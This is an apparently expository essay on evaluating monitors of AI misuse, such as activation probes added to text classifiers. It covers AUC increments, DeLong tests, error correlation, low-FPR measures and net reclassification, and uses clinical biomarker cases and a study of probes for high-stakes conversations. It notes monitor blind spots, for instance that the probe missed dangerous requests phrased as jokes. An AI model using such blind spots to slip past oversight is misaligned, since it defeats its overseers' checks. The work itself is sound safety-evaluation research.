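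Many published results for probes, including the sabotage tests of Hollinsworth and colleagues, come from comparing the probe alone with the text monitor alone. That comparison suits a probe meant to replace the text monitor. If the probe is meant to be added to the text monitor, the developer needs to know how much it increases the AUC, which the two separate AUCs do not determine. A probe with an AUC of 0.856 has a lower AUC than a text monitor with 0.921, yet adding it could raise the monitor's AUC to 0.961 or leave it unchanged.

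### Strong associations that barely improve classification

C-reactive protein is one of many markers that are associated with a disease but barely improve its prediction. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance of a Diagnostic*, explain why this happens. Epidemiologists often report the strength of an association as an odds ratio. For a test with a yes-or-no result, it is the odds of a positive result among cases divided by the odds among non-cases:

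$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{1-\mathrm{TPR}} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

A marker with an odds ratio of 3, which counts as strong in research on the causes of disease, catches only 25% of cases at an FPR of 10%. To catch 80%, it would have to flag almost 60% of healthy people. According to *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, even a marker with an odds ratio of 50 flags about 7% of non-cases when it catches 80% of cases.

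Safety monitors have to work at far lower false positive rates. At an FPR of 0.1%, an odds ratio of 3 corresponds to catching 0.3% of harmful exchanges. The invented Monitor A, with a TPR of 70% at that FPR, has an odds ratio of about 2,300. Tests with the same odds ratio can also differ in ways that matter to whoever handles the flags. In an example from Pepe and colleagues, a test catches 97% of cases with an FPR of 6% in men, and 94% with an FPR of 3% in women. The odds ratio is 507 for both, although healthy men are twice as likely as healthy women to get a false alarm.

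A marker can also be clearly associated with an outcome yet add little to the accuracy of an existing marker. Pepe and colleagues examined two blood markers of pancreatic cancer, CA-19-9 and CA-125. After adjusting for CA-19-9, they found that CA-125 had an odds ratio of 2.54 per unit (p = 0.002). But at an FPR of 5%, adding CA-125 to CA-19-9 raised the share of cancers detected only from 68% to 71%. Similarly, if a developer fits a regression to text and probe scores and the probe's weight is clearly not zero, the probe has some information that the text classifier lacks, but it may be too little to matter.

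### Testing whether an increment is real

A small increment may also be luck. Luck is easier to rule out when both monitors score the same exchanges, because an unusually easy sample raises both AUCs and changes their difference much less. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta\mathrm{AUC}) = \sqrt{V_c + V_b - 2C}$$

where $V_c$ and $V_b$ are the variances of the combined and baseline AUCs and $C$ is their covariance. Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.010. If the monitors score separate samples, $C$ is zero and the difference has a standard error of 0.014, so an increment of 0.01 is well within chance. If they score the same sample and their AUCs have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.0045 and the same increment is more than twice as large as its error.

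DeLong and two colleagues published the standard test for this paired comparison in 1988. For each monitor, the test calculates the share of harmless exchanges that score lower than each harmful one, and the share of harmful exchanges that score higher than each harmless one. The spread of these shares gives the variance of each AUC, and how much the two monitors' shares vary together gives the covariance. The test then divides the difference in AUC by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains.

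The DeLong test fails in a situation very common in biomarker research, where researchers fit one regression with the old marker and another with both markers, then compare the AUCs on the same patients. These models are nested, meaning that the larger becomes the smaller when the new marker's weight is zero. *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) examined this practice. Enserro and Miller summarise its finding that when the new marker is worthless, the difference in AUC has a strongly right-skewed distribution with a median near zero, rather than the normal distribution the test assumes.

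The reason is clearest with a probe that outputs random numbers. The regression gives it a weight close to zero, so the combined monitor ranks the exchanges almost exactly as the baseline does, and the two AUCs are nearly equal. Because the weight was fitted to these same exchanges, the small remaining difference tends to favour the combined monitor. Michael derives the distribution of this difference in *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values*. With a worthless marker, the difference typically shrinks in proportion to the sample size, whereas ordinary sampling error shrinks only with its square root. Michael also reports that researchers noticed the problem because the test kept returning non-significant results for markers that other evidence had shown to be informative. A developer who made this mistake could therefore dismiss a useful probe.

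Statisticians disagree about how widely the objection applies. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* argues that researchers should test the new marker's weight in the regression, for instance with a likelihood ratio test, and should not also test the AUCs. Both tests address the same hypothesis, and requiring both to reach significance makes real improvements harder to detect. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* defends DeLong's test for its intended use, comparing two already fixed models on an independent sample, even when the models are nested.

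The second position suits monitors well, because developers can usually hold back data. They can fit the combined monitor on one set of exchanges, freeze it, and run DeLong's test on another. A confidence interval for the increment is more useful than a test of whether it is zero, since with enough data even a trivial increment becomes statistically significant. Enserro and Miller found in simulations that intervals based on the normal distribution were adequate only when the added marker was strong. They recommend the percentile bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement many times, recalculates the increment each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

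### Two monitors with normally distributed scores

A simple model shows what determines the size of an increment. Suppose the text classifier's scores follow a normal distribution among harmless exchanges and another among harmful ones, with the same standard deviation. The separation $d_1$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and $d_2$ is the same quantity for the probe. If one takes a random harmful exchange and a random harmless one, the difference between their scores has mean $d$ and variance 2, so the chance that the harmful one scores higher is

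$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 2 gives an AUC of 0.921, and a separation of 1.5 gives 0.856.

The best combined monitor is a weighted sum of the two scores. Its separation $D$ depends on $d_1$, $d_2$ and the correlation $r$ between the two scores among exchanges of the same class, which the model takes to be equal for harmful and harmless exchanges:

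$$D^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2r\,d_1 d_2}{1 - r^2} = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - r\,d_1)^2}{1 - r^2}$$

The right-hand form isolates what the probe adds. It is never negative, and it is zero when $d_2 = r\,d_1$.

AUC cannot exceed 1, so a strong baseline leaves little room for improvement. The table shows the effect of adding the same probe to three baselines of increasing strength. The probe has a separation of 1, and its errors are independent of the baseline's.

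| Baseline AUC | Combined AUC | Increment | Baseline TPR at 0.1% FPR | Combined TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.760 | 0.841 | 0.081 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.022 | 13.8% | 19.7% |
| 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.004 | 46.4% | 52.9% |

The AUC increment in the last row is a twentieth of that in the first, but the number of additional harmful exchanges caught at a strict threshold is more than twice as large. The interpretation of an increment of 0.004 therefore depends on whether the baseline AUC is 0.98 or 0.76.

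### Errors that overlap

The correlation $r$ measures how much two monitors tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both may score a harmless question about pesticides as dangerous, or a harmful request in coded language as safe. The next table varies only the correlation, with the classifier's separation fixed at 2 and the probe's at 1.5.

| Within-class correlation | Combined AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
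|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.921 | 37% | 14% |
| −0.5 | 0.993 | 88% | 66% |
| 0 | 0.961 | 57% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.929 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 0.921 | 37% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.933 | 42% | 16% |

The probe has an AUC of 0.856 in every row. If its errors are independent of the text classifier's, adding the probe doubles the share of harmful exchanges caught at an FPR of 0.1%, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.75, it adds nothing. Making the probe more accurate might not help if it also made the probe more like the text classifier.

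The small recovery at a correlation of 0.9 occurs because the best weight for the probe is negative there, so the combined monitor uses the probe to cancel noise that the two scores share. Even a probe that cannot detect harm can help in this way. Suppose the classifier gives higher scores to anything about chemistry, and a probe detects chemistry, which is equally common in harmful and harmless exchanges, so the probe's own AUC is 0.5. If its correlation with the classifier is 0.5, subtracting the right amount of its score raises the AUC from 0.921 to 0.949, a larger gain than the 0.856 probe achieves at the same correlation. However, this gain disappears if the relationship between topic and score changes after deployment.

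Medical researchers encountered the problem of overlap in screening for ovarian cancer. Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building Multi-Marker Algorithms for Disease Prediction*, started from a study in which 27 additional markers, many of them good predictors alone, failed to improve substantially on an established marker, CA-125. They showed that a marker negatively correlated with the established one can always raise the AUC, while a positively correlated marker usually adds little. *Microsimulation model to predict incremental value of biomarkers added to prognostic models* estimates the effect of correlation for heart disease, using simulated patients modelled on 8,491 Framingham study participants, whose standard risk factors gave an AUC of about 0.8. Hypothetical new markers raised the AUC by 0.002 to 0.024 when positively correlated with the standard factors, by 0.003 to 0.051 when uncorrelated,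 and by 0.026 to 0.101 when negatively correlated.

A developer estimating $r$ has to calculate it separately for harmful and harmless exchanges, because two good monitors will agree across mixed traffic just by both giving harmful exchanges higher scores. In a test set with equal numbers of each class, the two monitors in the table would have an overall correlation of 0.42 even if their errors were independent. The harmless exchanges with the highest scores matter more than the rest because they set the threshold, and two monitors that agree only weakly on ordinary traffic might agree strongly on those. Anthropic has measured the correlation between probes and text classifiers in its own system, but few other developers have published such figures.

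### Small increments at strict thresholds

The AUC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that average, so a monitor that went from catching nothing in that range to catching everything would gain at most 0.001 in AUC from that range. For a developer with millions of exchanges a day, this may be the only range that matters. In the example with independent errors, most of the 0.040 increment comes from thresholds that no such developer would use.

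The AUC can also mislead in the other direction, because an increment does not show where along the curve the improvement lies. *Performance of a multianalyte test as an aid for the diagnosis* compared CA-125 alone with a panel of five blood markers for ovarian cancer. The panel raised the AUC from 0.843 to 0.884, almost the same increment as in the example. At an FPR of 10%, the panel caught 77.5% of cancers, compared with 62.5% for CA-125 alone. At an FPR of 5%, the rates were 69.5% and 62.5%, so the panel's advantage was less than half as large. The AUC does not show whether any of that advantage would remain at an FPR of 0.1%.

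The calculations with normal distributions have a similar weakness, because their results at an FPR of 0.1% depend on the extreme upper tail of the harmless scores, and real tails are rarely normal. If the traffic includes security researchers or toxicologists whose legitimate questions score very high, the monitor will catch fewer harmful exchanges at strict thresholds than you would expect from its AUC.

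### A study of high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues provide a real example of the AUC and the TPR at a strict threshold giving different impressions. They trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's output could have substantial consequences, for example when a user asks a chatbot for medical or investment advice. A positive case is therefore not necessarily misuse. The training data were about 8,000 synthetic examples written by GPT-4o, and the probes were tested on six datasets that differed markedly from them. These datasets contained 6,461 test cases, half of them high-stakes, and included medical notes, posts about mental health, tool-use tasks and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

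The researchers compared six ways of pooling a probe's readings across a text. The attention probe, which they used in the main experiments, learns two directions in activation space. One gives each token a score for how high the stakes are, and the other determines how much weight that score gets. The text monitors were Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers only prompted some of them to classify the conversation, and fine-tuned others on the synthetic examples.

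The attention probe reached a mean AUC of 0.916, similar to text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, a millionth of the roughly 16 billion needed by a text monitor with 8 billion parameters. At an FPR of 1%, however, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best text monitor caught 55%. In a summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues identify that monitor as a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probe reads. The paper gives two figures for the monitor's mean AUC, 0.929 and 0.970, so the gap in AUC could be as small as 0.013 or as large as 0.054.

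McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone where false positives directly affect users. They see the probe as a first filter that might run at an FPR of 20 to 40%, where it catches far more than at a lower rate. A text monitor behind such a filter would still have to read 20 to 40% of the harmless traffic.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On a multilingual collection of attacks, the probes beat every text monitor except Llama-3.3-70B. On the mental health posts, nearly all the text monitors beat the probes, and the researchers do not know why. Handwritten tests exposed some of the probe's weaknesses. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also tended to miss dangerous requests phrased as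 jokes.

These results all compare one monitor with another. The study's cascade comes closer to measuring what one monitor adds to the other. The probe scored every case, a text monitor then read a share of them, those nearest the median probe score, and the final score for those cases was the average of the two monitors' scores. Most of these combinations had a higher AUC than either monitor alone. A fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters was worse than the probe, yet adding it improved the result, which suggests that the two made partly different errors. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did as well reading 40% of the cases in a cascade as it did reading all of them alone. The cascades typically matched a text monitor's performance at a half to a third of the cost.

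The exception was the strongest baseline, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Adding the probe did not raise its best AUC, although the cascade came close to that AUC with much less computation. The researchers gave both scores equal weight, so the probe might still have helped with different weights. In the normal model with separations of 2 and 1.5, an equal average does almost as well as the best weights when the errors are independent, but at a correlation of 0.75 it lowers the AUC from 0.921 to 0.907, while the best weights leave it unchanged. A developer should fit the weights on separate data before deciding that a probe adds nothing to a strong classifier.

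The cascade's design also suits a test set in which half the cases are positive, because the median score then falls where the probe is least certain. When only 0.01% of traffic is positive, the median exchange is plainly harmless, and a cascade that forwarded cases near the median would run the text monitor needlessly. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this selection rule in deployment.

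Their probe improved quickly with examples from the setting where it would be used. Adding 32 labelled examples raised its mean AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples took it above 0.97, higher than every text monitor in the study. The researchers did not give the text monitors the same additional examples, so it is unclear how much of that lead would remain against a fine-tuned text monitor.

### Measures for low false positive rates

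The simplest way to address the AUC's insensitivity is to report the TPR at a fixed FPR, as McKenzie and colleagues did at 1%. The developer chooses an FPR that the review process can handle, sets each monitor's threshold to produce it, and compares the share of harmful exchanges each monitor catches. This measures performance at the FPR the monitor will run at, but a single threshold makes poor use of the data, and two monitors can rank differently at 1% and 0.1%.

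The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. Dividing it by that FPR gives the average TPR over the range. For the two monitors with independent errors, the average TPR below an FPR of 1% rises from about 26% to 44%, a far more visible gain than the 0.040 in full AUC. Pepe and colleagues consider comparisons over a relevant range of FPRs more appropriate for screening than comparisons of the full area. Researchers can also use the partial AUC to build the combined monitor. *Biomarker selection for medical diagnosis using the partial area* describes a search for the weighted sum of markers that maximises it, which may differ from the sum that maximises the full AUC.

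Even a partial AUC limited to FPRs below 1% gives nine-tenths of its weight to rates above 0.1%. A log-scaled AUC corrects this by plotting the FPR on a logarithmic axis, so that the step from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as the step from 0.1% to 1%. Over those two steps, the average TPR in the example rises from 16% to 30%. A logarithmic axis can't include zero, so it has to start at some positive rate. The starting point affects the result, so two log-scaled AUCs are comparable only if they cover the same range.

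All three measures are noisier than the full AUC because they depend on the few harmless exchanges with the highest scores. In a test with 10,000 harmless exchanges, only ten lie above the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%. With so few, the true FPR at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. For the baseline classifier in the example, this uncertainty alone means the TPR could be anywhere from about 10% to 18%. Sampling a limited number of harmful exchanges adds further error. With 100 of them, an observed TPR of 28% has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points.

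The smallest dataset in the high-stakes study had 86 test cases, of which 43 were low-stakes. One false positive among those 43 gives an FPR of 2.3%, so a threshold that keeps the FPR at or below 1% must allow none, and the highest-scoring low-stakes case determines the TPR. Averaging over a range of thresholds smooths the estimate somewhat, but it still depends on the same few cases. A developer comparing monitors at an FPR of 0.1% therefore needs at least tens of thousands of harmless exchanges. These are easy to collect from ordinary traffic if the developer can find and remove the harmful ones. Real harmful exchanges are much scarcer, and their number usually limits how small an increment the test can detect.

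## Net reclassification improvement

Because promising heart markers hardly changed the AUC, some researchers concluded that they had to wait for better markers. Others blamed the AUC, since doctors use a risk model to sort patients into groups for different treatment, not to rank them. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2007) therefore proposed counting how many people a new marker moves into a more appropriate group, and called the result the net reclassification improvement (NRI).

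### Counting moves between risk groups

A reclassification table shows each person's risk group under an old model and a new one. Pencina and colleagues discuss an example by Ridker, Cook and two others, who added C-reactive protein and parental history of heart attacks to a cardiovascular risk model for women. The AUC rose only from 0.805 to 0.808, but about 30% of the women changed risk group.

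A large number of moves does not show that the moves were right. Suppose a new model moves 100 people from the group with a 10–20% risk to the group above 20%, and 25 of them later fall ill. The observed rate of 25% fits the new group, yet 75 of the 100 moved in the wrong direction. Pencina and colleagues therefore counted people with and without events separately:

$$\mathrm{NRI} = \big[P(\text{up}\mid\text{event}) - P(\text{down}\mid\text{event})\big] + \big[P(\text{down}\mid\text{no event}) - P(\text{up}\mid\text{no event})\big]$$

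"Up" means the new model puts a person in a higher risk group than the old one did. The first bracket is the event NRI and the second is the non-event NRI. Each ranges from −1 to 1, so their sum ranges from −2 to 2.

The team tried the measure on 3,264 participants in the Framingham Offspring Study, of whom 183 had a first coronary event within ten years. They sorted everyone by predicted risk into three groups (below 6%, 6–20% and above 20%), first without HDL cholesterol in the model and then with it. Adding HDL moved 29 of the 183 people with events to a higher-risk group and 7 to a lower one, a net gain of 12%. Among the 3,081 people without events, 174 moved down and 173 moved up. The NRI was 0.121 (p < 0.001), and the AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.774 (p = 0.092).

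Pencina and colleagues presented this as an improvement that the AUC alone would have missed. But part of the contrast comes from their significance test. They used DeLong's test to compare two nested models fitted to the same participants, and the test tends to miss real improvements in that situation. HDL's weight in the regression had a p-value below 0.0001.

The NRI depends on where the boundaries between groups lie, and the 2007 paper warns that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. In 2011 Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg published a category-free version, which counts any rise or fall in a person's predicted probability $p$:

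$$\mathrm{NRI}_{>0} = \big[P(p_{\text{new}} > p_{\text{old}}\mid\text{event}) - P(p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{old}}\mid\text{event})\big] + \big[P(p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{old}}\mid\text{no event}) - P(p_{\text{new}} > p_{\text{old}}\mid\text{no event})\big]$$

The 2007 paper had already introduced a companion measure that needs no groups and takes the size of each change into account. The integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) compares average predicted probabilities, written here with a bar:

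$$\mathrm{IDI} = \big(\bar p_{\text{new, event}} - \bar p_{\text{old, event}}\big) - \big(\bar p_{\text{new, no event}} - \bar p_{\text{old, no event}}\big)$$

When Pencina and colleagues added HDL, the average predicted risk rose from 0.120 to 0.128 among people with events and fell from 0.0570 to 0.0566 among the rest. The IDI, calculated from the unrounded risks, was 0.009. Cook notes that IDI values are typically low, hard to interpret, and strongly dependent on how common the event is.

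### The NRI of Monitors B and C

A monitor usually sorts exchanges into only two groups, flagged and not flagged. An exchange moves up if the new monitor flags it and the old one did not. The reclassification table for the invented Monitors A and B is below.

| Exchanges | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 66 | 4 | 14 | 16 | 100 |
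| Harmless | 600 | 400 | 300 | 998,600 | 999,900 |

Among harmful exchanges, 14 move up and 4 move down, so the event NRI is 10/100, or 0.100. Among harmless ones, 400 move down and 300 move up, so the non-event NRI is 100/999,900, or 0.0001. Monitor B's NRI against A is the sum, about +0.100. Monitor C flags 8 more harmful exchanges than A and 3,000 more harmless ones, so its NRI is 0.080 − 0.003, or about +0.077. By this measure, C's improvement over A is more than three-quarters of B's.

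Exchanges that both monitors flag add equally to both monitors' rates and cancel out. With two groups, the NRI is therefore just the change in the TPR less the change in the FPR:

$$\mathrm{NRI} = (\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{old}}) - (\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{old}})$$

The formula gives a percentage point of harmful traffic the same weight as a percentage point of harmless traffic. In the example, one point is a single harmful exchange but 9,999 harmless ones. Monitor C catches 8 more harmful exchanges than A, so it could wrongly flag almost 80,000 more harmless ones before its NRI fell to zero.

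The same arithmetic is less of a problem in cardiology. In the Framingham data, with 183 events and 3,081 non-events, one person with an event counts as much as about 17 without. According to Cook, a commonly suggested threshold for starting statins implies a similar ratio, 12 to 1. A developer might accept 9,999 false flags to catch one exchange about a biological weapon, but would be unlikely to do so for every kind of misuse. The ratio should depend on how much worse it is to miss a harmful exchange than to flag a harmless one, but in the NRI it depends only on how rare harm is.

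A developer can also raise the NRI by lowering a threshold, without adding any information. Suppose Monitor A's scores follow the normal model used earlier for the AUC. A TPR of 70% at an FPR of 0.1% then implies a separation of about 3.6. If the developer lowered A's threshold until A flagged 4,000 harmless exchanges, as many as C does, it would catch about 83 harmful ones. Its NRI against its old setting would be +0.129, higher than B's or C's, without a probe. C catches only 78 at the same FPR, so on these assumptions its probe has made the monitor worse. Comparing the two monitors at the same FPR would have shown this.

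### What the sum conceals

*External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* compared SQLape, a tool that served as a quasi-standard in Switzerland, with two models that predict unplanned hospital readmission, the LACE+ index and the Epic model. The two models had almost identical NRIs, although they reclassified patients very differently. LACE+ changed little, with an event NRI of 1.0% and a non-event NRI of 3.3%, which add up to 0.042. The Epic model moved most patients into a higher risk group whether or not they later returned to hospital, so its components were 71.5% and −67.2%, which add up to 0.043.

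People also misread the sum as a percentage of patients. Kurt and colleagues cite an NRI of 14.1% for C-reactive protein, but this does not mean that 14.1% of people moved to a more accurate risk category. The same total could come from a gain among people who later fell ill, a gain among people who stayed well, or a large gain in one group and a smaller loss in the other.

With three or more groups, the NRI also ignores how far an exchange moves. A developer might clear most exchanges, send some to a human reviewer and block the rest. If a new monitor sends a harmful exchange to the reviewer instead of blocking it, a person can still catch the mistake, but nobody will if the monitor clears it. Both moves lower the NRI by the same amount. Cook describes a version weighted by the number of groups crossed, but its results are usually close to the original unless many people cross two or more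 groups. That version also gives every step the same weight, though steps rarely matter equally.

*A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* (Mühlenbruch, Kuxhaus and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with five risk groups. The study added family history to a German diabetes risk score and tested the new score on 21,846 people, 727 of whom developed diabetes. In the NRI, a person who crossed the boundary at a five-year risk of 0.88% counted as much as one who crossed at 16.21%, although a doctor would be far more likely to act on the second change. A developer whose monitor has three possible outcomes should therefore look at each type of move separately rather than rely on a three-group NRI.

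### Overconfident scores can look like an improvement

*A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (Hilden and Gerds, 2014) raises the deeper objection that poorly calibrated models can look better than they are on the NRI and the IDI. In one simulation, Hilden and Gerds took the model that had generated the data, by definition the best possible model, and still "improved" it without adding any measured information.

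For example, suppose a text classifier scores half the exchanges in a test set at 0.8 and the other half at 0.2. It is perfectly calibrated, so 80% of the first half and 20% of the second are harmful. Changing every 0.8 to 0.95 and every 0.2 to 0.05 adds no information and makes the scores overconfident.

| Measure | Original scores | Overconfident scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmful exchanges | 0.68 | 0.77 |
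| Average score of harmless exchanges | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The IDI is +0.18. Of the harmful exchanges, 80% move up and 20% move down, and the proportions are reversed for the harmless ones, so the category-free NRI is +1.2 out of a possible 2. The AUC stays the same because the scores keep their order. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), gets worse.

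The Brier score behaves this way because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Neither the NRI nor the IDI is a proper scoring rule, so exaggerated probabilities can score better than true ones on either measure. Cook notes that the IDI comes close to being proper in very large samples when the models fit well.

### Useless markers on fresh data

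Testing the models on fresh data does not make the NRI reliable, although it is a sound precaution with the AUC. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015) warn in *The net reclassification index (NRI)* that a large NRI on independent test data may only reflect a poorly fitting model.

Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, demonstrated the problem on a simulated group of 10,000 people. They fitted two models to 419 of these people, one with an established risk score and one that added four markers of pure noise, and tested both on the remaining 9,581. The noise made predictions worse, lowering the AUC by 0.012. Yet the category-free NRI was +0.129 and the two-group NRI was +0.023, both with p-values below 0.001. In 100 repetitions with different random splits, the category-free NRI was significantly positive 62 times and the two-group NRI 82 times, while the change in AUC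 was never significantly positive.

In *Net risk reclassification p values*, Janes, Li and Pepe (2014) simulated studies of a more typical size. They drew each study from a population of 10,000 with an event rate of 10.2% and four markers with no predictive ability, using 420 people for training and 420 or 840 for testing. A valid test at the 5% level should wrongly find an improvement in about 5% of such studies. The NRI test gave false positives in 63.0% of the training sets and in 18.8% to 34.4% of the test sets. The likelihood ratio test gave them about 5% of the time, and the change in AUC rarely did. Janes and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop reporting p-values for the NRI.

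The 2015 blog post *Net Reclassification Index* explains how noise can produce a positive category-free NRI. Logistic regression, the usual way to combine a new marker with old ones, adds up the weighted markers to get the log odds of an event, then converts the log odds into a probability. A useless marker gets a small weight by chance, so it shifts each person's log odds slightly at random. Fitting keeps the average prediction roughly the same among people with the same old score.

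But equal steps in log odds are not equal steps in probability. If a person's probability is 0.10, raising the log odds by 0.5 takes it to 0.155, a gain of 0.055, while lowering them by 0.5 takes it to 0.063, a loss of 0.037. For steps of this size to keep the average at 0.10, about 60% of such people must move down and 40% up. At a probability of 0.90, about 60% must move up instead. People with events tend to start with higher predictions, so a larger share of them move up than of people without events, and the NRI is positive.

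In a test set that is half harmful, a calibrated text classifier might score half the exchanges at 0.9 and half at 0.1. With steps of the same size, an uninformative probe would move 58% of harmful exchanges up and 58% of harmless ones down, for a category-free NRI of +0.31. If nearly all the predictions were close to zero, as they should be in real traffic, both harmful and harmless exchanges would move down more often than up, by about the same margin, and the effect would almost vanish. Many studies of monitors use test sets that are half harmful, so their predictions are spread widely enough for the effect to matter.

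Fan and colleagues attribute the false improvements to models that fit poorly, whereas the blog post attributes them to the curved relationship between log odds and probability. In the post, replacing logistic regression with a linear model brought the average NRI of a useless marker close to zero. Even zero is too high, because the marker had made the predictions slightly worse. Both explanations support Fan and colleagues' advice to use measures that a bad fit cannot inflate, such as the Brier score, measures based on the ROC curve, and net benefit, which weights false positives by the harm they do.

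### What the defenders say

Pencina and colleagues proposed the NRI in 2007 as an addition to the AUC, not a replacement. They kept improvement in the AUC as the first criterion, recommended checking calibration whenever researchers add a marker, and suggested weighting the NRI's two components differently when missed cases and false alarms matter differently. Many of the later problems came from studies that reported only the total NRI with a p-value. The original paper had encouraged this by supplying a significance test and presenting HDL's NRI as highly significant.

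According to Enserro and Miller, Leening and colleagues answered the objection about calibration by arguing that Hilden and Gerds's example does not apply to models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method for logistic regression, because such models always get the average prediction right. However, scores can have the correct average and still be overconfident. The overconfident scores in the example above average 0.5, which is the share of harmful exchanges in the test set. Maximum likelihood also ensures a correct average only on the data used for fitting, whereas Janes and colleagues found false improvements in separate test samples from the same population.

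Leening and colleagues' practical advice is more useful. According to Cook, they suggest recalibrating both models on the new population before judging what a marker adds to discrimination. That would restore the overconfident scores in the example to 0.8 and 0.2, and the false improvement would disappear. A developer would need labelled examples from real traffic to recalibrate, and Hilden and Gerds doubt that recalibration solves every problem.

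Cook defends reclassification tables more than the NRI. A new model might reorder thousands of low-risk people without changing anyone's treatment, or it might move people across the treatment threshold with little change in the ranks. A table distinguishes these situations if its boundaries correspond to real decisions. In her step-by-step recommendations, Cook puts the table third, after a likelihood-based test of the marker and a check of each model's calibration and discrimination.

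She also describes a way to test whether the moves in a table are accurate. For each cell, the researcher compares the observed event rate with the rate each model predicted. If the marker is useful, the old model's predictions should be wrong in the cells where people have moved, and the new model's should be closer. This check also reveals the overconfident scores in the example, because only 80% of the exchanges scored 0.95 are harmful.

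Cook explains that the two-group NRI becomes a proper measure of discrimination when researchers set the boundary between groups at the event rate. It then equals the difference between the two models' maximum values of TPR minus FPR. But the event rate is seldom a sensible threshold for action. In the Women's Health Study, where the average ten-year cardiovascular risk was about 3%, this boundary would put 28% of the women in the high-risk group. In traffic with a prevalence of 0.01%, a developer would have to flag every exchange with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful.

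### Why probe scores suit the category-free version badly

Even when every score is calibrated, the category-free NRI does not measure how much a probe improves a monitor. In the normal model, adding a probe with independent errors raises an exchange's probability of harm whenever the probe's score is above the midpoint between the harmful and harmless averages. With a separation of 1, this happens for 69% of harmful exchanges and 31% of harmless ones, so the category-free NRI is 0.77. The text classifier's strength does not affect this result, so the NRI would be the same for all three baselines in the earlier table, even though adding the probe raised their AUCs by 0.081, 0.022 and 0.004. Cook describes the category-free NRI as a measure of association, like the odds ratio, and not of model improvement.

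Probes trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts also overstate harm in real traffic. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the true odds of harm are 9,999 times lower than in such a mix, so a score of 0.99 corresponds to roughly a 1% chance of harm. If a developer compared a text classifier calibrated to real traffic with a combined monitor fitted to an even mix, the combined monitor would give nearly every exchange a higher score, whether harmful or harmless, and the category-free NRI would be close to zero even if the probe were excellent. An overconfident combined monitor could instead produce a large NRI with a worthless probe. Neither distortion affects the AUC or the TPR at a fixed FPR.

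Most score changes would not affect what the monitor flags, because almost all traffic scores far below the threshold. A harmless exchange whose score falls from 0.00002 to 0.00001 still counts as much as one that the monitor stops flagging.

### Reading the table for a monitor

The reclassification table is still useful to a developer as long as the harmful and harmless rows are kept separate and both monitors run at realistic thresholds. It contains information that the two monitors' error rates do not. A combined monitor that catches 10 more harmful exchanges overall might catch 10 new ones and lose none, or catch 40 new ones and miss 30 that the current monitor catches. In the second case, the developer should find out what the 30 have in common before switching. They might all be in one language, or include the most dangerous requests.

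The table also shows that switching from Monitor A to Monitor B replaces some flags with more accurate ones. Of the 314 exchanges that only Monitor B flags, 14 are harmful, or 4.5%. Of the 404 that only Monitor A flags, 4 are harmful, or 1.0%. Together the two sets contain only 718 of the million exchanges, so the developer can read them all.

The two rows differ greatly in precision. For a component in which a share $u$ of the $n$ exchanges moves up and a share $d$ moves down, Mühlenbruch and colleagues give the standard error as

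$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{u + d - (u - d)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error for Monitor B's harmful exchanges is 0.041, so the 95% interval for the net gain is about 2 to 18 exchanges per hundred. For the harmless exchanges, the interval around the net reduction of 100 flags is about 48 to 152. Almost all the uncertainty in the total NRI comes from the 100 harmful exchanges. As with the AUC, bootstrap intervals matter most when researchers fit and test the models on the same data. If the developer has frozen both monitors and tests them on new exchanges, and each row has enough moves, the formula and the bootstrap should roughly agree.

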